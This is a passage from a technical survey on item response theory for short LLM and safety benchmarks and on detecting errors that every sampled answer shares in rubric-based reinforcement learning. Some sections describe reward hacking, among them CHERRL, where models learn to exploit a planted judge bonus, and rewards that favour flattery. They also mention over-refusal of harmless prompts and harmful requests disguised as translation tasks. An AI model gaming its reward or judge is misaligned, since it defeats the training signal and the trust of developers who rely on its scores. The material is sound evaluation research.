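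*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Its method, Fluid Benchmarking, updates the ability estimate after each answer, then picks the unused question with the most information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), at that ability. A language model that keeps answering correctly therefore gets harder questions, and one that keeps answering incorrectly gets easier ones.

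They tried the method on versions of six models saved at different points in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. In the table, rank error is the average number of places between a model's rank on a test and its rank on a second benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is the sum of the changes in score from one saved version to the next, divided by the overall change.

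| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, scored by ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With ten questions, about 60 per cent of the reduction in rank error comes from scoring by ability and the rest from choosing the questions. With 500 questions, the choice of questions hardly affects the ranking but still halves the fluctuation.

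Fluid Benchmarking also avoids mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, and a set chosen by Fluid Benchmarking contained 0.01. When the answer key is wrong, strong models do no better than weak ones, so the question has low discrimination. But a correctly labelled question that strong and weak models both get wrong also has low discrimination, and the results alone do not show whether such a question is mislabelled or too hard for all the models.

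### Short tests of safety

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to eight safety benchmarks. Some contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, one contains harmless requests that look harmful, and others test truthfulness or the handling of health questions. The researchers collected one answer per item from up to 192 models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most probable tokens.

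On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank as the tests grew, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Fixed tests of 25 items also reduced the error, from 0.062 with random items to 0.047 for strictness in refusing requests, but only from 0.067 to 0.065 for the handling of harm in context.

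Estimates of discrimination are unreliable when there are thousands of items and fewer than 200 models. If all the stronger models pass an item and all the others fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the item's discrimination, *a*, grows without limit. Picking the items with the highest estimates then favours those whose estimates are most inflated by chance.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting the models into two halves and fitting each separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 per cent of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38 per cent on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. *Regularization*, which here means adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised these figures to 68 and 76 per cent. Without it, a developer may build a test largely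 on chance patterns in the sample.

Before fitting, the researchers deleted items that had no valid answers or on which all the models scored the same, leaving 5,067 of 5,255. Items that every model failed therefore made up at most 3.6 per cent of the total. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also deleted items before building fixed tests, removing those whose scores had a variance of 0.01 or less. They had at most 82 models per benchmark, and a single dissenting model out of 82 gives a variance of 0.012, so their rule removes exactly the unanimous items.

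In their experiment on AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk, six adaptively chosen prompts per model ranked ten new models almost as the whole benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Six prompts can rank the models because a model that does well in one category tends to do well in many others, but they cannot show how a model behaves in each of the 314 categories.

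### One hundred prompts, ten of which every model fails

In an invented example, twenty models answer 100 safety prompts. All of them respond safely to 40 prompts, and they differ on 50. The last ten contain a harmful request hidden inside a translation exercise, and every model complies. A developer then builds a test from the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination, all of which are among the 50 where the models differ. Three of the twenty models get the following results.

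| Model | Safe on the 40 easy prompts | Safe on the 50 contested prompts | Safe on the 10 translation prompts | Full score | Short test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 0 | 90 of 100 | 25 of 25 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 0 | 75 of 100 | 16 of 25 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 of 100 | 7 of 25 |

The short test ranks the three models correctly with a quarter of the prompts. Suppose the fitted model gives each of the twenty a 1 per cent chance of passing a translation prompt. With *a* = 1, the prompt's information is about 0.01, compared with up to 0.25 for a contested prompt. The developer would need about 25 translation prompts to learn as much about ability as from one well-matched contested prompt.

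Model A fails only the ten translation prompts, and any one of them is enough to disprove the claim that A is safe on these prompts. Yet A gets a perfect result on the short test, which includes none of them. If the developer had drawn 25 prompts at random, the test would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten.

The developer can partly correct for this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fit a curve that predicts the full score from the short test. In the example, such a curve would convert 25 out of 25 to 90 out of 100. But suppose a new model D responds safely to all 100 prompts. It also gets 25 out of 25, so the curve predicts 90 for it too. The short test then can't even rank the models correctly, because the one safe model gets the same score as the best of the unsafe ones.

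### Does selection change what a test covers?

If questions in some subjects discriminate better than those in others, selecting questions by discrimination shifts the balance of a test, as Cox found with science examinations. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted each MMLU subject separately, using results from more than 6,500 models and model variants. The table gives the three subjects with the highest average discrimination and the three with the lowest.

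| Subject | Questions | Average discrimination | Questions with zero discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 1.93 | 5 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 1.88 | 97 |
| High school psychology | 545 | 1.87 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.24 | 58 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.17 | 46 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 0.16 | 121 |

A question's information grows with the square of its discrimination, so a question with the average discrimination for government carries about 150 times as much information at its peak as one with the average for high school mathematics. A developer who picked the most informative questions from all subjects together would probably select very little mathematics. The comparison is rough because each subject has its own ability scale, and it also depends on the models tested. Most came from an archived leaderboard, and the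 typical high school mathematics question was far above their average level, but the same questions would be easy for the strongest models of late 2026.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues guard against such shifts by fixing how many items come from each benchmark. A single test shared by all the benchmarks still covers each one less well than a separate test would. A 25-item test devoted to truthfulness ranked models on TruthfulQA with a correlation of 0.73, but when the 25 items had to cover all eight benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60.

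Translating questions also changes their discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about a hundred models on school mathematics in eleven languages and on a version of MMLU in seven. On a scale where 1 means that the questions rank in the same order in every language, the mathematics questions scored 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination.

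They then kept the most informative half of the questions and checked whether it ranked new models as the full set did. On MMLU, a simpler model that assumes equal discrimination gave a median correlation of 1.00. The two-parameter model gave 0.83, still higher than the roughly 0.70 for random questions. When they chose the questions in one language and ranked the models in another, the simpler model gave 0.88 and the two-parameter model gave 0.78. Most of that difference came from difficulty estimates that transferred less well, and using discrimination to select questions lowered the correlation by only 0.02. On the mathematics test, every method stayed above 0.94, so the size of the danger depends on the benchmark.

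A test can separate models more widely while ranking them less accurately. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports this on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Selecting 100 questions using results from one model family, Qwen3, gave a separation of 1.43, compared with 1.30 when using several families. But agreement with the full ranking was 0.73 instead of a perfect 1.00.

Filtering does not usually overturn rankings, though. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) examines three published subsets of coding benchmarks. Scores and the gaps between models changed, but the analysis did not establish that any two models switched order. On the MMLU questions kept for MMLU-Pro, a harder version, the order changed more than in random subsets, mostly among models that scored near chance.

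### What one ability scale hides

The two-parameter model assumes that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. It cannot represent two models with opposite strengths. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, therefore used a model that places language models and items on a common map:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

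Here *p_mi* is the chance that model *m* passes item *i*, θ_*m* is the model's overall ability and β_*i* is the item's easiness. The last term is the distance between the model's position *z_m* and the item's position *w_i*. A model does better on items close to it than expected from its overall ability.

Luo and colleagues fitted this to the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Two of the models differed by only 14 right answers in total, but on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong. The clearest pattern appeared in Web of Lies, a yes-or-no task about who is telling the truth.

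| Model | Right when the correct answer is "Yes" | Right when the correct answer is "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 49% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 92% |

The breakdown suggests that BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma each give the same answer whatever the question, although their totals look like guessing. The data record only whether an answer was right. BgGPT would score among the best models at this task on a short test that happened to contain mostly "Yes" questions.

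Safety benchmarks have a similar structure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one common factor explains 47 per cent of the variation in the models' abilities, while three explain 77 per cent. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses everything passes every test that uses a harmful request and fails every test that uses a harmless one, so a single safety score may be a poor measure of how often a model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

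### Ranking as a legitimate purpose

The researchers who build these tests mostly say they want to rank models, and dropping unanimous items is sensible for that purpose. Spagliardi and colleagues measure success by agreement with the full ranking. Their approach also separates models that ordinary scores barely distinguish. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95 per cent, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

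A single evaluation of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can cost hundreds of dollars. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents passed, which removes 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and preserves rankings well. Selecting the hardest tasks instead gave a rank correlation of only 0.64 and predicted agents' full scores less accurately than guessing the average. Ndzomga advises developers to report rankings from the reduced test, not raw scores, and calls the method inappropriate when they need to make absolute claims about capability.

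Ndzomga also argues that absolute scores are misleading even on a full benchmark, because the tasks are not a representative sample and graders make mistakes. A distortion that raises or stretches all scores equally leaves the ranking intact. The argument against absolute scores is a good reason to distrust a general claim that a model is "90 per cent safe", but a much weaker reason to distrust a claim about particular prompts. If a model gives harmful help on ten known prompts, the developer does not need a representative sample to know that those ten responses are a problem.

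Adaptive testing also helps because it matches the difficulty of the questions to the model. A strong model that passes all the contested prompts moves on to harder ones. In the example, models A and D would both soon reach the translation prompts, and their results there would separate them. But this fails if the developer has removed those prompts by deleting all unanimous items before fitting. Hofmann and colleagues also acknowledge that questions none of the original models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot tell the easier ones from the harder ones until someone refits it with newer results.

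A discriminating or adaptive test is therefore the right tool for choosing between models, following progress during training or checking many small updates. Sampling items from the whole range of difficulty is safer for estimating one model's average score. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) reports that this gave the smallest errors overall for an agent that its developers kept changing, while two more complex methods did worse than random sampling once the subset reached 200 items. A claim that a model is safe on a given set of prompts requires running all of them. Between full runs, the developer in the example could add the ten translation prompts to the short test. This would lengthen the test from 25 prompts to 35 and show at once if a new model passed any of the ten.

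### Unanimous within a model, contested between models

Spread comes from differences between one model's answers in training, but mainly from differences between models in a benchmark. Suppose twenty models answer the patient on warfarin, and model *m* gives the bleeding warning in a share *p_m* of its answers. As with a judge's verdicts, the variance of the scores on this item splits into two parts, here the variance between models, Var(*p_m*), and the average variance within a model. Three extreme cases show how much these two parts can differ.

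| Share of answers with the warning | Variance between models | Variance within a model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for ten models, 0% for the other ten | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% for every model | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% for every model | 0 | 0 |

When ten models always give the warning and ten never do, none of the twenty can learn to give it by comparing its own answers. But the item splits the models evenly, and if the ten that pass are also the more capable ones, a test author will select it among the first. When every model gives the warning half the time, the item is ideal for training but useless for ranking the models. Both methods pass over the item only when no model ever gives the warning.

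When each model answers an item only once, some of the apparent disagreement between models is variation within individual models, even at a temperature of zero. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same items to the same model again, typically 2.8 per cent of scores changed on one benchmark and 25 per cent on TruthfulQA, where small differences in wording can change the automatic score.

A benchmark therefore misses less when its items are selected using a wider range of models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues narrowed one analysis from 192 models to the 134 with complete scores, twelve more items became unanimous. A developer who selects items using only successive versions of one model will discard more of the items that other models could have solved, because those versions probably share many errors.

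## How can errors that every answer shares be found?

Other models can expose an error that one model always makes, but during training a developer may have only the model's own answers and a judge's verdicts. Comparing eight answers with each other does not show whether they are all good or all omit the same thing. The evidence has to come from something other than their differences, such as the pass rate, a person who reads some of the answers, or a list of requirements written before the answers were generated.

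### Unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied this problem in classifiers that keep advertisements away from web pages with hate speech or adult content. It distinguished *known unknowns*, cases where a classifier is unsure, from *unknown unknowns*, cases it gets wrong with confidence. People usually looked for errors by labeling the cases where the classifier was least certain. This finds known unknowns but tends to miss unknown unknowns, much as selection by spread tends to miss consistent errors.

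Finding errors through random checks can take a lot of work. Suppose 0.1 per cent of pages contain hate speech, and a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of hateful pages and 95 per cent of harmless ones. A person would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

Attenberg and colleagues paid people up to 50 cents for each page they found that the classifier misclassified, with higher payments for errors made with higher confidence. For hate speech, 27 per cent of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9 per cent of pages sampled evenly across the classifier's confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were over 25 per cent and 16 per cent respectively. In a quarter of the errors that the paid searchers found, the classifier had labelled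 the page harmless with 100 per cent confidence.

A paid search finds errors but does not show how many there are, because people look where they expect to find them. In an early version, participants mostly submitted harmless pages the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than the hateful pages it had missed.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues automated part of the search. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. Their method sorted the confident predictions into groups of similar pictures, had a person check one picture from each group, and then had more pictures checked from the groups where errors turned up. It repeatedly selected pictures of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and rarely selected white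 cats.

The method does better than random checking only if errors cluster. Some clustering seems likely in language models, since a model that omits one warning about a drug interaction may omit others. A developer who finds one such omission should therefore check similar prompts next.

### Recording pass rates before filtering

Recording how many answers pass each criterion before a filter discards anything is the way to tell unanimous failures from unanimous passes that takes the least extra computation. A system such as DAPO has already generated and graded the answers, so it only needs to store the counts. Other methods skip prompts before generating answers, which leaves no results to record for those prompts, so a developer who uses one needs to run some of the skipped prompts anyway.

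The record should cover individual criteria, because a prompt's total reward can vary while one criterion always fails. It should also combine results from several visits to the same prompt. After eight failures in a row, the 95 per cent upper limit on the pass rate is still 31 per cent. After 40 failures in a row over five visits, it is 7 per cent, assuming the pass rate hasn't changed.

A consistent error is missing from the record if nobody wrote a criterion for the requirement it violates, or if the judge counts it as a pass.

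### HarnessRL's diagnosis

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a record of this kind to diagnose why a rubric has stopped giving a useful signal. In their system, HarnessRL, a language model examines the answers, the score on each criterion and the results of earlier visits to the same prompt. It then uses three questions to label each criterion.

| Question | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model produce what the criterion requires? | No answer meets the criterion now, and none did on earlier visits | Blind |
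| Has the model already mastered it? | Every answer has met the criterion on recent visits | Saturated |
| Does meeting it reflect a better answer? | The answers that pass share only a superficial feature, such as extra length or flattery | Spurious |

Any other criterion gets the label "agree". A criterion that an earlier answer met but no current answer meets also gets this label, because HarnessRL attributes the current failure to chance. HarnessRL also flags a saturated criterion if the answers meet it only through generic content, such as a disclaimer or a polite closing. Blind criteria call for hints during sampling, saturated prompts for less frequent sampling, and spurious criteria for a rewritten rubric.

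Wang, Lin and colleagues measured how common these failures are by examining pairs of answers at the end of 500 steps of ordinary GRPO training with a 4-billion-parameter model. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each pair without seeing the rubric.

| Rewards of the two answers | Class | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, below 50 points out of 100 | Blind | 12.0% |
| Equal, 50 points or more | Saturated | 15.6% |
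| Different, but not in the stronger judge's order | Spurious | 34.0% |
| Different, in the stronger judge's order | Agree | 38.4% |

There was no usable contrast in 27.6 per cent of the pairs, and in another 34.0 per cent the contrast did not track quality. In 19.8 per cent of all pairs, the reward favoured the answer that the stronger judge considered worse. The contrast was spurious in nearly half of the pairs with different rewards, which is a serious objection to treating contrast as a sign of a good criterion.

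However, the 12.0 per cent is not a count of consistent errors. As in RACE, answers that all omit the bleeding warning can still score well, and their pairs then count as saturated, or often as "agree" if the answers also differ on the dose. The labels for individual criteria would show the omission, but the published shares are for pairs.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Three human annotators checked 50 labels of each kind and upheld nearly all the blind and saturated labels, 90 per cent of the "agree" labels and 86 per cent of the spurious ones. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the stronger judge's rankings scored 0.82 against the consensus of two annotators, and the annotators scored 0.84 against each other.

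HarnessRL takes about 1.6 times as much computation per step as GRPO. Less than a third of the extra computation goes to labelling criteria and proposing changes, and half goes to testing those changes. The stronger judge takes additional computation, but Wang, Lin and colleagues used it only for their analysis.

### Passes that should be failures

When every answer makes the same error, a judge can miss it and pass them all. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

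Fan and Yoon measured how often this happens with a deletion test. They took 1,000 answers that had passed during training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that one criterion required. Of the answers each judge had credited when intact, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead removed generic statements and left the required content in place, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent. Deleting the required content therefore made less difference than one would expect, although some edits may have left traces of it.

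If all eight answers about warfarin vaguely mention talking to a doctor, a judge like these could easily pass them all on the warning, and the pass-rate record would show 8 of 8.

A second judge can catch some of these cases. Every 20 steps, Yang and colleagues grade the model's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. They track the *overclaim fraction*, the share of criteria that the training judge passes but the stronger judge rejects. This requires a second set of verdicts but no human labour. They look mainly for a gap between the judges that widens during training, and they note that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove this widening. A developer looking for consistent errors should also check the gap at the start of training, since an omission the model has always made may never widen it.

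### How many unanimous items to check

Someone has to read the answers to find errors that no criterion covers. Suppose all eight answers agree on 600 of 1,000 items. A physician checks a random 60 of the 600 and finds that the model is wrong on 6. The best estimate is that the model is consistently wrong on 10 per cent of the 600, or about 60 items. The exact 95 per cent interval for 6 out of 60 runs from 3.8 to 20.5 per cent, so the true number could be from about 23 to 123.

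Finding no errors is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a share *p* of the items is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is 4.9 per cent. So 300 checks without an error give about 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/*n*. If the physician had found no errors in 60 checks, up to 29 of the 600 items could still have been wrong.

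The number of checks needed rises steeply as errors become rarer. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, the physician needs 29 checks if one item in ten is wrong, 299 if one in a hundred is, and 2,995 if one in a thousand is. At ten minutes per check, 299 checks take about 50 hours.

The physician should spend most of that time on unanimous passes, because the pass-rate record already lists the unanimous failures. A few unanimous failures are still worth reading, in case the criterion or the judge is wrong. The physician should read each answer in full before looking at the rubric. Otherwise the audit will only repeat the judge's work and miss requirements that the rubric lacks.

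### Checking risky items more often

A simple random sample spends as many checks on a question about spelling as on one about warfarin. A developer can check dangerous subjects more often and still estimate the total number of errors, by weighting each error by the inverse of its item's chance of selection. If π_*i* is that chance, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i\ \text{checked and wrong}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

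Suppose 100 of the 600 unanimous items concern dangerous medicines, and the physician checks 40 of these and 20 of the rest.

| Subject | Items | Checked | Errors found | Weight of each error | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicines | 100 | 40 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Everything else | 500 | 20 | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The weighted estimate is 35 errors. Without the weights, 5 errors in 60 checks would give an estimate of 50, because the sample contains too many items from the subject with more errors. Attenberg and colleagues' comparison sample had a similar bias, because they deliberately included many pages on which the classifier was unsure. In that sample, the classifier was wrong on 16 per cent of the pages checked for adult content, a much higher rate than normal.

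The weighted estimate is less stable because the single error among the other subjects raises it from 10 to 35, and a different sample of 20 might have contained no errors or two errors.

Weighting also can't correct for items that have no chance of selection, such as prompts that a filter has deleted. HarnessRL avoids this problem in training by never letting a prompt's sampling weight fall below 0.17 of the normal one. It samples mastered prompts less often but gives each draw of them proportionally more weight in the update.

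### Criteria that predate the answers

A developer can cover what all the answers omit by having experts write criteria before the model answers, using only the prompt and medical guidelines, and keeping those criteria throughout training. The rubric gates in Direct Reasoning Optimization use requirements from the reference answer for a similar reason.

HarnessRL has *anchor criteria*, whose wording it may not change. It can change their weights relative to each other, but their combined share of the rubric stays the same. In prompts without anchors, criteria can be deleted and later restored. For one such prompt, about the properties of cellulose filter paper, HarnessRL deleted a criterion at step 130 that required naming a chemical reaction, and restored it at step 260.

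The fixed set mostly takes expert time. Judging answers on criteria where they rarely differ also takes computation, but the developer can run the set only on occasional saved versions of the model. Experts overlook things too, and if a language model writes the set, it may leave out the same warning as the model in training.

### Does the model lack the ability or the habit?

When the pass rate on a criterion is zero, the developer can find out why the model fails by adding the criterion to the prompt and sampling another group. This requires eight more answers and their verdicts per prompt.

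Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of test to see which features a 4-billion-parameter model could produce on request. The model complied in 100 per cent of trials when asked for specific words, 95 per cent when asked to praise its own answer, and 66 per cent when asked for a particular structure. The lower rate suggested that the structure was hard for the model to produce, which would explain why that behaviour spread more slowly in training than the others.

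A criterion may state the missing fact, so the developer can start with a vaguer request and add detail only if the model still fails.

| What the developer adds to the prompt | If the model now passes |
|---|---|
| "Consider the patient's other medicines" | It knew the danger but did not mention it |
| "Say whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" | It knew the danger but did not connect it with the question |
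| The full criterion | It can write the warning but may not have known the fact |

If the model fails even with the full criterion, the judge or the criterion may be at fault, so a person should read the answers.

A new group can also score higher by luck, so the developer should compare it with a second group sampled without the hint. HarnessRL uses a fixed threshold to account for luck. Before training, Wang, Lin and colleagues measured how much the average reward varied between groups for the same prompt when nothing had changed. They accepted a hint only if it raised the average by at least 10.2 points out of 100, a change that luck alone would exceed about 5 per cent of the time.

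### Planting a known error

A developer can test these checks by introducing an error. For the patient on warfarin, the developer could delete the warning from eight answers that contain it, then run them through the usual scoring and filtering. A system that reports only contested criteria will not report the missing warning, but the pass-rate record should show that 0 of 8 answers passed. If it shows 8 of 8, the judge is giving credit for missing content, as in Fan and Yoon's deletion test.

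Developers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors their checks miss. Suppose a developer plants 50 errors and the checks find 40 of them. The detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 66 to 90 per cent. If the same checks find 24 real errors, there are probably about 30 in total, of which the checks missed about six. This assumes that real errors are as easy to detect as planted ones, but they may well be harder, since developers can plant only the errors they think of.

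Wang, Hao and colleagues plant a bias in the judge instead. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contains an irrelevant feature, such as a particular word or a blessing. They also keep the score without the bonus, so they know roughly when the model begins to exploit the bias. They test whether an AI agent can identify that point from the training logs alone.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the researchers think the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn from the bonus. Once every answer in a group contains the feature, the bonus cancels out, but the separate score without the bonus still shows the problem.

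### When the judge makes the same mistake

Several of these methods, and the cross-model probe for self-consistent errors, rely on a second language model. They fail if the second model shares the first one's mistake.

Different models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random picks would have matched 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

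When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A judge that treats ibuprofen as safe for this patient will mark all eight answers correct.

Choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

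$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With probes on the models' activations, pairs of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 per cent against 9.8 per cent, and with another type of probe it was higher, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4 per cent. The formula shows why improving accuracy can matter more than reducing correlation. If both models wrongly accept 20 per cent of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers them to 4.2 per cent.

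Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a pair of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. On three datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts were false, and this check could prove errors in 2 to 11 per cent.

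The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. It also can't detect omissions. A model may reject the claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and still never mention the danger when a patient asks about knee pain.

### Why a larger panel of judges does not solve the problem

If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict is only as reliable as that of

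$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve similar evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores removes most of the random noise, but it reduces bias only as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would. The panel therefore looks more certain while staying almost as biased as a single member.

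Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and wrong on 29 of those. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so the rate of clear mistakes is probably lower.

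For the same reason, requiring judges to agree protects against a mistake by one judge but not against one they all make. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the consensus of three leading models as its reference and describes this consensus as stronger than the training judge but "not ground truth".

The correlation between pairs of models also does not determine how often all of them fail together, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time and any two of them err independently, so the correlation between any two is zero. If the number of wrong models on each question is always even, all three never fail together, but if it is always odd, they can all fail together on a quarter of the questions.

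Chen found that all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 3.0 to 8.1 per cent). The rate predicted from pairwise correlations was about 2 per cent. Some of these shared failures may come from errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which a person would have to check.

### Evidence of a different kind

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that comparing judges with each other can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose an answer has true quality *q*, and judge *j* gives it the score *q* + *e_j*, where *e_j* is the judge's error. Now suppose that the true quality is lower by *h*, and every judge's error is higher by the same amount. The scores do not change:

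$$(q-h) + (e_j+h) = q + e_j$$

The disagreement between the judges does not change either. The developer can't tell the two cases apart without an outside measure of quality or an assumption about the errors.

A single outside measure may be wrong, and its errors look the same as errors shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The developer calculates how far the judges deviate from each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets of deviations. The measures' errors cancel on average in this covariance. Afrin and Shihab recommend two measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models.

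For the patient on warfarin, the two measures could be a database of drug interactions and a physician who reads the answers. A second physician would add less than a different kind of measure, because people share errors too. Kohli calculated that human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three datasets.

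## What can training do about a criterion that every answer fails?

When all eight answers omit the warning about bleeding, criterion C gives GRPO no training signal, so discovering the omission does not correct the model. The developer has to create a signal that the model's own answers don't contain. One way is to put the criterion in the prompt during training, so that some answers meet it. Another is to work out what the model would have written if the prompt had mentioned the criterion, and train the model towards that.

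### Showing the criterion to the model

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, introduced RuscaRL, which adds part of the rubric to the prompt and gives each answer in a group a different amount of help. In a group of *G* answers, the prompt for answer *i* contains this share of the criteria:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{G-i}{G-1}\,h(t), \qquad h(t) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[\alpha(t-t_0)]}$$

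Here *t* is the fraction of training completed, *t*₀ is the point at which the help has halved, and α sets how abruptly it fades. The first factor falls from 1 for the first answer to 0 for the last, and *h*(*t*) reduces the help for all answers as training goes on.

With eight answers and the four criteria of the warfarin example, the prompts at the start of training contain 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 criteria, so each criterion appears in half of the prompts on average. If the model gives the warning whenever the prompt asks for it, C changes from a criterion that every answer fails to one that some answers pass and others fail, with nearly the largest possible spread.

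When RuscaRL includes the criteria in the prompt, a warning that the model would normally give once in a thousand answers can appear in half the group. RuscaRL then removes the criteria before it calculates the update, so training raises the probability of the warning in reply to the patient's original question.

*Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HeRL, which helps the model only after it has failed. HeRL samples a group of answers as usual, then shows the model the highest-scoring answer and the criteria it missed, and asks for a revision. If several answers tie for the highest score, the model revises each, and the best revision joins the group. In the example, the best answer lacks only the warning, so a successful revision scores 1.00.

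| Answers | Reward in HeRL | Advantage in plain GRPO | Advantage in HeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision with the warning | 1.00 | – | +2.11 |
| The original best answer | 0.76 | +1.98 | +1.16 |
| Three that pass A and D | 0.50 | +0.54 | +0.11 |
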